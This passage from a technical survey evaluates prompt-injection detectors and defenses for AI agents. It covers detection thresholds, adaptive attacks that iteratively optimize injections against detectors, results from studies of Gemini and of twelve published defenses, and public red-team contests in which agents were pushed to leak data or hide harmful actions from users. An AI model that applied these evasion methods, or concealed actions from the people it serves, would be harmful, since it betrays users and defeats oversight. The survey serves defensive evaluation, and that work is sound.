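| BIPIA and AgentDojo | TPR at 1% FPR | 0.01 |
| AgentDojo and τ-bench | TPR at 1% FPR | 0.28 |
| BIPIA and τ-bench | TPR at 1% FPR | 0.31 |
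| AgentDojo and τ-bench | FPR on benign outputs | 0.67 |

So a detector's false alarms on one agent benchmark predict its false alarms on the other fairly well, but its detection rate on one is a poor guide to its detection rate on the other. With only fifteen detectors, the correlation between detection rates could be zero, weak or moderate.

Some of the disagreement between detectors and BIPIA's labels is about what counts as an attack. Many of BIPIA's injections ask for something harmless and unrelated to the user's task. Apart from PIGuard, no detector caught more than 39% of these. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) dropped several BIPIA categories, such as requests to recommend a book, on the ground that a detector is arguably right to give them low scores. A low TPR on BIPIA may therefore overstate the danger. This doesn't explain PIGuard's misses on AgentDojo, where every injection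 tries to make the agent take an action.

Some detectors did well in both agent environments. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on agent data, caught 82.2% of injections in AgentDojo and blocked none of its tasks. In τ-bench it caught 100% and blocked 1.6% of tasks. Wolf Defender was nearly as good, though its developers had evaluated it on attacks taken from AgentDojo and do not publish its training data. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data. But Sheltron was also trained on agent data and caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections. Prompt Guard 2 had no such training, according to its documentation, and still caught more than half in each environment with few false alarms.

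The good results come from small samples. By the rule of three, a defense that blocked none of 97 tasks could still block 3% of such tasks in the long run. Real tools also return messier text than simulated ones, and formatting alone can change the FPR. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's FPR at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in its TPR. But at an FPR of 1%, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of injections.

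### Setting the threshold in advance

Jacob et al. and Liu both used the benign texts in the test set to choose the threshold for an FPR of 1%. Both acknowledge that this isn't possible in deployment. A company has to choose its threshold before it sees the traffic, usually by scoring a sample of benign texts and taking the value that only 1% of them exceed. The FPR in deployment will be 1% only if benign traffic gets scores similar to the sample's.

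Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied it to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users. The FPR on ToxicChat was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Because the threshold was set on only 200 prompts, chance could raise the FPR to about 9%, but that is too low to explain these results. On a second collection of real prompts, the FPR exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

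Choosing the threshold on other ToxicChat prompts brought the FPR back to between 3.2% and 5.4% but also lowered the detection rate. On Llama 2, MTK's average TPR over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The higher figure had depended on a threshold that would have flagged far more than 5% of real users' benign prompts.

Some detectors read the internal state of the language model they protect, so updating that model can also make a threshold out of date, even if the traffic stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), one such detector's FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after an update. No AUC in the main comparisons changed by more than 0.006, so monitoring only the AUC would not have revealed the problem. Resetting the threshold on benign prompts, which required no new labels, restored the FPR in all nine comparisons in the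 study's first phase. But the sample has to be free of harmful prompts. When high-scoring harmful prompts made up 1% of a sample of 1,000, the reset threshold caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

Resetting the threshold works only if the detector can still tell attacks from benign text. Biswas set the thresholds of three public detectors for a 1% FPR on deepset's legitimate prompts, then applied the same thresholds to other data. The hijack injections in the table are BIPIA instructions that change the form of the model's answer, for example by translating or encoding it. NotInject consists of benign prompts containing words common in attacks.

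| | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign texts flagged** | | | |
| deepset's legitimate prompts | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| BIPIA documents | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| NotInject | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| deepset's injections | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Hijack injections | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
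| Hijack injections, threshold reset on BIPIA documents | 99.3% | 96.0% | 100% |

In the last row, the threshold gives an FPR of 1% on the documents themselves, and the detectors miss nearly all the injections. Their AUCs on these injections are between 0.42 and 0.63, so they can hardly distinguish the injected documents from the clean ones, and changing the threshold can't fix that. This is a loss of ranking ability on unfamiliar data, like the one Fomin measured by leaving out datasets.

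Biswas also tested a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge, and it failed in a different way. At the threshold from deepset's prompts, it missed 80.5% of the hijack injections and flagged only 0.1% of the clean documents. Its AUC on those injections was 0.909, so a lower threshold would probably have caught many more at an acceptable FPR. Rewording a judge's question has a similar effect to changing its threshold. Across four wordings that Fomin tried, a judge's TPR on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's benign emails.

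### Confident misses

Some applications block inputs with high scores, allow those with low scores and send the uncertain ones to a person or a stronger model. This works only if missed attacks tend to have middling scores. Biswas tested this by measuring severity, which is the average of 1 − p over the attacks a detector misses, where p is the probability of an attack that the detector assigns to a text. A severity of 1 means that the detector gave every missed attack a probability of 0. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and type of attack with enough misses to measure it, even though the share of attacks missed ranged from 8% to 97%.

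That result is less striking than it looks, because a missed attack scores below the threshold t by definition, so its severity must be above 1 − t. The thresholds in this study were between 0.004 and 0.028, which forces severity above 0.97. Biswas points this out and adds that the missed attacks' scores averaged between 0.001 and 0.007, which is not far below the threshold where it was lowest.

Another figure from the same study avoids the problem because it averages over all attacks and needs no threshold. It implies that the larger Prompt Guard 2 gave the 150 hijack injections an average attack probability of 0.3%, the smaller one 0.5%, and ProtectAI v2 15%. So both Prompt Guard detectors did score these injections as almost certainly benign, while ProtectAI v2 scored them as benign with less confidence.

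Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, found the same pattern at the default threshold of 0.5. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 93% of the attacks in their test and gave the missed ones an average probability of 0.011, although a missed attack could have scored anywhere up to 0.5. Their test contains 47,611 texts, and 86% of its attacks come from BIPIA, apparently including the harmless requests that Biswas removed, so some of those low scores may be reasonable. Biswas's smaller set does not have this weakness, and the two studies together are stronger evidence than either is alone.

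Lan and colleagues then tested sending uncertain inputs to a reviewer, GPT-5.5. They started with the inputs the detector was least certain about and increased the share sent for review until the whole system missed no more than 1% of attacks. Each of the three detectors they tried had to send about 92% of all inputs to the reviewer to reach that target. At that point, the system flagged between 41% and 46% of benign inputs, partly because they had set the reviewer to put avoiding misses ahead of almost everything else. A reviewer set to flag fewer inputs would raise fewer false alarms, but it still couldn't catch attacks that the detector never sends to it.

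Calibration error, a standard check of a detector's probabilities, can hide confident misses when attacks are rare. It is the average gap between the probabilities a detector assigns and how often attacks occur among texts with similar scores. Biswas tested the larger Prompt Guard 2 on 838 BIPIA documents, 60 of which were attacks containing scams or misinformation, and found an error of 0.062. That looks low, but a detector that gave every text a probability of zero would have had an error of 0.072. On the 60 attacks alone, Prompt Guard's error was 0.907.

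To find out whether the missed attacks were dangerous, Biswas gave the 210 injected documents to two small language models with no other defense. The models followed 41% and 43% of the injected instructions. The attacks that ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed succeeded 38% to 44% of the time, and those they caught would have succeeded 37% to 46% of the time.

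## What happens when attackers respond to the defense

The detectors in Biswas's tests missed attacks from a static attack set, a fixed list written without any particular defense in mind. An attack is adaptive when the attacker revises it in response to the defense.

Some new evaluations still omit adaptive attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (September 2026), for example, assumes an attacker who gets no feedback from the detector. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detectors that screen web pages, does include an adaptive part, which first tries the injection found on a page and, if that fails, revises it based on the agent's response.

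### Average success and the best attack

Let s(x) be the probability that an attack text x succeeds against a defended system. A static test draws attacks from some distribution D and estimates their average success:

E[s(x)], with x drawn from D

An attacker needs only one text that works. If X is the set of texts that the attacker can find and try within a budget, such as 100 queries or $10 of computing, the attacker can reach a success rate of

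max s(x), over all x in X

Suppose a defense stops 990 of the 1,000 attacks on a public list, which gives an ASR of 1%. If the other ten work every time, an attacker who finds one of them will succeed 100% of the time. The 1% doesn't measure how long it would take to find one.

The attacker can't choose everything, however. Someone who plants an injection in an email picks its wording but not the user's request or the private data in the conversation. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a report on Google DeepMind's own models, therefore write the attacker's goal as

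x* = argmax over x of E[A(M(u, d, x))]

Here u is the user's request, d is the private data, M is the model's output, and A is 1 if that output sends the data to the attacker and 0 otherwise. The average is over users and their data, and the maximum is over texts. Attackers can't see real users' data, so they approximate the average by trying each text on invented conversations.

Sometimes an attacker can choose a different attack for each target. Suppose one attack works in half of the test scenarios and a second works in the other half. Each has an ASR of 50%, but an attacker who picks the right one each time succeeds in every scenario. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner therefore suggested, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), scoring a defense on each input against the attack that works best on that input.

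### Repeated attempts

Even an attacker who learns nothing can try again. The arithmetic is the same as for an agent's false alarms: if each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. A defense that stops 99% of attempts would therefore probably fail at least once against an attacker who makes 100.

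Real attempts are not independent, for three reasons. First, an ordinary classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so resending a blocked message achieves nothing. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so resending can work on them, but less well than the formula predicts. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates from tests of a small open model that ten independent attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, compared with 93.6% for sending one prompt ten times (95% interval 82% to 99%).

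The second reason is that some targets are harder than others. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time against one target in ten and never against the rest. The average success rate is 1%, as before, but 100 attempts per target would break only 10% of the targets instead of 63%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this kind of variation in data on repeated jailbreak attempts with 159 harmful requests. The formula described each request well, but the average over requests rose more slowly. For most of the models it followed a power law,

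−log(ASR after k attempts) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this happens when enough requests have a success rate close to zero. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the exact shape of the curve but agrees that success rates vary between requests. Extrapolating from one average success rate is therefore unsafe, whichever curve is right.

The third reason is that attackers learn, so later attempts can be more successful than earlier ones. Shi and colleagues started with an injection that worked in 4% of test conversations with Gemini 2.0. They repeatedly made small random changes to its characters and kept the best version so far. After 100 steps, it worked in 32%. The formula can therefore understate the success of an attacker who improves a failed attack, even though it overstates the success of one who only repeats it.

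### Twelve defenses against adaptive attacks

The broadest test of this kind is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025). Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations attacked twelve published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

All their attacks follow one loop: propose candidate texts, score the results, select the most promising candidates, and update whatever proposes the next ones. They used four families of attack:

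- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to a text would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for successful ones. For each test case, the attacking model had 32 sessions of five attempts.
- Search keeps a pool of candidates and has a language model write new versions of them. The limit was 800 queries per scenario.
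- Human red-teaming leaves the whole loop to people.

The paper distinguishes three levels of access to a model: its internals, its outputs with their probabilities, or its outputs alone. When the search attacked a detector, it received the detector's decision and confidence score after each attempt. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of the paper that described the defense.

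The benchmarks also varied, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defense's original evaluation. They used HarmBench for jailbreaks and AgentDojo for agents. For the remaining injection defenses, they used OpenPromptInject and Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The table gives results for the eight defenses other than ordinary detectors.

| Defense | Method | Benchmark | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
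|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | AgentDojo | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | AgentDojo | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt, optimized against known attacks | HarmBench | Not given | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | HarmBench | Not given | 100% |
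| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Alpaca | Not given | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | AgentDojo | 2% | 96% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether a text disrupts a secret instruction | OpenPromptInject | Not given | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | AgentDojo | 23% | 95% |

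(The figures for MELON are for Llama 3.3 70B. The adaptive ASR was 76% when the attacker did not know how MELON works.)

The range from 1% to above 95% somewhat overstates the contrast. Spotlighting's 1% was measured on MetaSecAlign, a model that already had its own defense. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting's ASR rose from 28% to 99%. The adaptive figures also leave out GPT-5 Mini, where the search succeeded in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 69% with prompt sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers reported the 2% figure for their model, but Nasr and colleagues measured 5%.

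On AgentDojo, the reported attack success rate for adaptive attacks was above 90% against three of the four detectors (ProtectAI, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor) and 71% against PIGuard.

| Detector | User tasks completed | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Median queries to first success | Adaptive ASR, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| ProtectAI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
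| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

(All columns but the last are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median leaves out scenarios where the search failed. The ASRs for ProtectAI exclude some scenarios.)

Only PIGuard went from a perfect static result to a poor adaptive one. Prompt Guard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of the static attack, a single well-known template, so even a static test on AgentDojo would have shown that they were weak. PIGuard was the hardest detector to beat, but the agent completed only 39% of its tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. This fits Zhuowen Liu's finding that PIGuard blocks most harmless AgentDojo tasks.

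The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so any of the detectors would have appeared to protect it perfectly. But the search broke the model in 75% of scenarios, both with no defense and with Prompt Guard.

### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran. Nobody told them which defenses might be in place. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON. According to the paper, they defeated every challenge.

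Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both the contest and the automated search. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%). This comparison favors the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on a scenario and the search ran only once on each. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The scenarios also overlap heavily. For each defense, the detailed results list one combination of user task and attacker's goal, repeated with different models, so the scenarios amount to far fewer than 29 independent tests.

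The share of submissions that succeeded was much lower. With Prompt Guard in place, it ranged from 1% to 24% depending on the model, and for five of the six models it was higher than without the detector. Prompt Guard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Contestants could choose where to spend their effort and reuse what had worked in other challenges. For three models with MELON or ProtectAI, the listed rate is 0.0%, which seems to contradict the statement that contestants defeated every challenge. This may be due to rounding or to the contest's stricter rule that the agent had to complete the user's task as well as the attacker's.

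### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers had already learned this lesson from image classifiers. Changes to a picture that are often too small for people to notice can make a classifier mislabel it. Many researchers proposed defenses, and others broke them with attacks designed for each one. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images. A year later, Athalye and colleagues argued that anyone who proposes a defense must attempt an adaptive attack on it, which they defined as one built after the defense is complete and with full knowledge of it.

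Defenses kept failing after researchers adopted this advice. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses published at leading conferences, even though their developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen. In *yet another broken defense*, Carlini (2024) describes a defense accepted at a leading security conference whose accuracy fell to 0% after he changed one line of the evaluation code.

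According to Nasr and colleagues, algorithms that need little computation broke image classifier defenses far more effectively than people could. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and skilled people often do better. A language model defense that survives an automated attack has therefore passed a weaker test than an image classifier that survives a standard attack.

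### Access, budget and sample size

One objection to Nasr and colleagues' results is that real attackers may lack a detector's confidence scores, 800 queries per target or the computing power to train an attacking model. Nasr and colleagues accept that they did not try to measure how hard each defense is to break. They follow the usual practice in computer security of assuming that the attacker knows the defense and has ample resources.

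The lack of scores does little to protect three of the four detectors. Anyone can download ProtectAI, Prompt Guard and PIGuard and read their scores on their own computer, so an attacker only has to find out or guess which one a company uses. Model Armor is proprietary, and a company can also keep its own detector private. In either case, an attacker would have to query the live system or develop the attack on a different one and hope it transfers. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), cite evidence that attacks often fail to transfer from open models to the leading commercial ones.

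Attackers, including the contestants, have also succeeded without scores. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacking model that receives only the defended model's outputs, and found leading defenses still vulnerable across 13 benchmarks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defenses, including PIGuard, Prompt Guard and MELON, against attackers who see only what the agent does. On a small model, Qwen3-4B, the most successful static attack on each defense had an average ASR of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had low static ASRs but adaptive ASRs of up to 50%.

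Those rates are well below the ones Nasr et al. found, which suggests that access or attack strength matters, although the models and scenarios also differ. Even the smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks may be overstated. He et al. ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they chose from cases where the model was vulnerable, and that choice could account for some of the increase.

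Successful searches usually needed few queries. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13 without a detector and between 21 and 46 with one. A typical success therefore needed far fewer queries than a limit of 800 allows, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. But an attacker might not get even 30 queries if a company bans users after a few flagged messages, as Shaheer and colleagues propose. None of these tests included such penalties. Bans would do less against an indirect injection that the attacker has perfected on a separate account or a copy of the system, because the victim receives only the finished text.

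A second objection is that the twelve results can't rank the defenses. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this, as they used different benchmarks and chose for each defense the attack they thought most likely to work. Even the four detectors, which were all tested against the search on AgentDojo, had different false-positive rates. PIGuard might lose its advantage if its threshold were raised until the agent completed as many tasks as it does with Prompt Guard.

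The search results on AgentDojo also rest on only 80 samples. PIGuard's 71% has a Wilson interval of about 60% to 80%, and the true uncertainty is larger because many samples share tasks. This is too imprecise to compare defenses with similar ASRs, but it is enough to refute a claim of robustness. The attack succeeded against PIGuard on 57 of the 80 samples, whereas a defense with a true ASR of 1% would have only about a 0.1% chance of allowing five or more successes in 80 independent samples.

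Defenders of detectors can argue that many attackers are unskilled and will copy a known attack. Nasr and colleagues agree that this gives detectors some value, but their results suggest that the value differs greatly between detectors. On the one static template they tried with Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard reduced the ASR from 30% to 0%, while Prompt Guard reduced it only to 26%, a drop of about three samples.

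### Google's tests of Gemini

Shi and colleagues used three automated attacks to write injections meant to make Gemini 2.0 reveal a user's passport number through a calendar tool. They first developed injections on the undefended model and tried them against eight defenses. Then they developed new injections against each defense. The table shows the most successful of the three attacks in each case.

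| Defense | ASR, developed without the defense | ASR, developed against the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections, placed in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Filter for improbable strings of words | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Asking the model to check its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that reads the retrieved text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
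| Warning placed after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Classifier that reads the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Looking at only one attack can exaggerate the effect of adaptation. Adaptation raised the success rate of one of the three attacks against Spotlighting from 18% to 82%, but another had already reached 75% without it.

In two rows, the adaptive attacks did worse. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defenses gave the attacks a poor signal of which changes were improvements. The classifier that reads the retrieved text was still vulnerable to attack texts developed elsewhere, so its ASR should be listed as at least 68%, the higher of its two results, instead of 15%.

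*RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist injections, reports an extreme case of this. The attack from *PISmith* got no reward in most of *RAISED*'s tests, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness, because a failed search doesn't show that no successful attack exists.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. In a set of 1,799 prompts, injections developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. But when new attacks were developed against Gemini 2.5, the strongest succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario and 53.6% in a similar email scenario, compared with 100% and 99.8% on Gemini 2.0. The training had helped, especially with email, but the drop from 92% to 18% greatly overstated the improvement. These attacks could also produce a highly successful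 injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10.

### Stronger attackers in 2026

Static attacks now rarely succeed against the leading models. In the November Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested whether this means prompt injection is solved. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make an agent call a harmless tool unrelated to the user's task. A group of 16 cooperating AI agents searched for an injection in each scenario. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for different combinations of attacking and defending models.

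| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% | 99% |

An adaptive test with either of the weaker attackers would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score. With the strongest attacker, increasing the budget from 150 to 320 queries raised the attack success rate against the model from 13% to 34%. So even an adaptive result applies only to attackers with the strength and budget tested, and it can become outdated when a better attacking model appears.

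Access to the defending model's reasoning mattered less than the attacker's strength. When the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, could read that reasoning, its attack success rate rose from 0% to 8% against Gemini 4 Argon and from 27% to 39% against another copy of itself.

These figures do not estimate how often attacks would succeed against Google's products, because Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defenses outside the model, and models may resist harmful requests more than harmless ones. In one test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, they left those defenses on. Their attack broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in six scenarios within 25 queries, while the only reproducible public adaptive attack they could find broke it in two. Most researchers keep their attack code or models private for fear of misuse, so a developer who relies on public attacks may run an adaptive test that is too weak to find much.

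### Defenses that held up better

Adaptive attacks don't defeat every defense. The most resistant one in Google's tests of Gemini 2.0 was the classifier that reads only the user's request and the model's response. Because it doesn't receive the retrieved text, an attacker can't write directly into its input, as they can with a detector that screens that text. Shi and colleagues caution that the test's simplicity probably helped both this classifier and the warning, since the attacker needed just one extra tool call.

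Ordinary program code can also perform the check. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code checked each response before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits cases where the developer knows exactly what must not get out. It would be harder to write one for an agent that has to send emails on a user's behalf.

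Training can help when the attacks improve along with the model. *CoER* (2026) trains a defending model and attacking models against each other. Its developers then froze the defender and kept training the attacker. On 1,187 test cases, the attacker never succeeded more than seven times, an attack success rate of 0.59%. The result is strong, but it covers only attackers from that training process. The thirteen image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also survived their developers' own attacks.

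He et al. train a model to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's task. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time, with an average of 2.9% on one model and 3.75% on another. With 40 cases per attack, an average of 2.9% means seven successes in 240 trials. If those successes were in seven different cases, an attacker who could choose the best of the six attacks for each case would succeed in seven of the 40 cases, or 17.5%.

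Some systems have the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these out because an injection can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack would fail in most of their scenarios. They note that such systems can handle fewer kinds of tasks. Other systems check each action against a fixed policy outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test for these defenses in which the attacker knows the policy and optimizes against it. As of June 2026, according to the paper, nobody yet knew whether the defenses would survive a strong attack of this kind.

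## What red-team competitions measure

In a red-team competition, an organizer pays members of the public to attack AI systems and records which attacks work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, supports these competitions because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets. A competition brings in hundreds of people who do the same, far more than most research groups could employ.

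### How a competition runs

Two of the largest contests took place on the Arena, the security company Gray Swan's online platform. The organizers write scenarios that each describe an agent, the tools it can call and a harmful behavior for contestants to bring about. In one scenario, the agent is a medical clerk that may look up only the current user's records, and contestants try to make it reveal another patient's. Contestants attack either directly, by talking to the agent, or indirectly, by filling in a piece of text that the agent will read, such as a product review.

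Contestants choose a scenario and a model, but the platform hides the models' names so that reputations don't influence the choice. They try an attack, read the agent's response and revise the attack. A program can check whether the agent made the forbidden tool call, and a language model grades anything a program can't, such as whether the agent's reply concealed the action from the user. Organizers award prizes for the number of successful attacks, speed or being the first to break a model.

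### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

Almost 2,000 people took part in the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. They competed for $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 language models in 44 scenarios. By the count of Gray Swan (2025), they made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded 62,000 times. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives these success rates per session:

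| Type of violation | Indirect attacks | Direct attacks | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 27.1% | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 36.8% | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| Revealing confidential data | 29.8% | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Producing prohibited content | 15.9% | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| Adopting a forbidden objective | None | 7.0% | 7.0% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones, and they were ahead in all three categories that had both.

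The overall ASR of 12.7% is only one of three that the contest supports.

| Denominator | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Attempts | About 3.4% |
| Sessions | 12.7% |
| Target behaviors | 100% |

The first figure is 62,000 successes divided by 1.8 million attempts. A session can contain several attempts, so the rate per session is higher. If both rates are based on the same successes, there were about 490,000 sessions with an average of 3.7 attempts each. In the last figure, a behavior counts as broken if anyone succeeded once, and contestants broke every behavior on every model. This rate can only rise as the number of attempts grows, so it depends on the size of the contest as well as on the models.

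### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's next large contest covered only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this in its reply. For example, an agent asked to check for urgent emails might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

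Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission, because participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit. Dziemian and colleagues report rates per attempt, which ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

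For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so no model became harder to break as the contest went on. The organizers removed only exact duplicates, so contestants could keep succeeding without finding new weaknesses, by changing a few words in an attack that had already worked. Dziemian and colleagues note that successes against several models sped up at certain points, possibly because contestants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it.

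Attackers can retry, so even a 0.5% success rate per attempt can leave a system vulnerable. If every attempt independently had a 0.5% chance, at least one would succeed 39% of the time in 100 attempts and 92% of the time in 500. The contest results don't fit this simple calculation. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in the 37 scenarios that count toward the results, or about 324 per scenario. With equal effort and a 0.5% chance everywhere, about seven scenarios should have remained unbroken, but 24 did. Contestants divided their effort unequally, which would leave more scenarios unbroken, but some scenarios were probably also much harder than others. An attacker who can choose among many targets may therefore need only a few attempts, while one who wants a particular result may fail after thousands.

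The 0.5% also counts all the failed attempts contestants made while searching for an attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on the models those attacks had originally broken, the ones on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. So someone who has already found a working injection has a much better than 0.5% chance of succeeding with it again, and can send the same email to many people.

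The requirement to hide the action also lowers the rate. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, but its reply met the judge's criteria in only about a quarter of those. The 2% figure is more relevant for an attacker who doesn't mind being discovered afterward.

### A contest against named detectors

Contestants in the Arena contests attacked models and agents. *LLMail-Inject* is more informative about detectors, because its 839 contestants had to get past a defense and knew which one they faced. They wrote emails to a simulated assistant that was summarizing messages or answering questions about them. An attack succeeded if the assistant retrieved the email, the defense failed to flag it, and the assistant sent a specified message to a specified address. Contestants could not see the assistant's reply, but they learned which of these steps had worked.

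The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions. It included three detectors: a text classifier that Microsoft uses in production, a language model acting as a judge, and TaskTracker. TaskTracker checks whether a model's task has changed by comparing the model's activations before and after it reads the emails. The organizers strengthened the defenses and ran a second phase in March and April 2025, with 90,916 submissions.

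| Defense | Teams that succeeded | Submissions before first success | Recall, first-phase attacks | Recall, second-phase attacks | Ordinary Enron emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | Not given | Not a detector | Not a detector | Not a detector |
| TaskTracker (Phi-3) | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% | 89.6% | 4.0% |
| Language model judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |
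| All combined | 16.6% | Not given | 99.8% | Not given | 10.0% |

(The first column is the share of teams that succeeded among those that tried, for GPT-4o-mini in the hardest type of task. The second is an average over all task types and includes only teams that eventually succeeded. The combined recall leaves out spotlighting and includes a second version of TaskTracker.)

The judge detected 99.4% of the first-phase attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool, but almost a third of the teams that tried got an attack past it and achieved their goal. Both results are possible because most of the attacks in the recall test were not written to get past the judge, while the teams that faced it could keep revising until something worked. Teams made an average of 506 submissions before their first success. A few persistent teams probably raise that average, since the standard deviation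 is 948.

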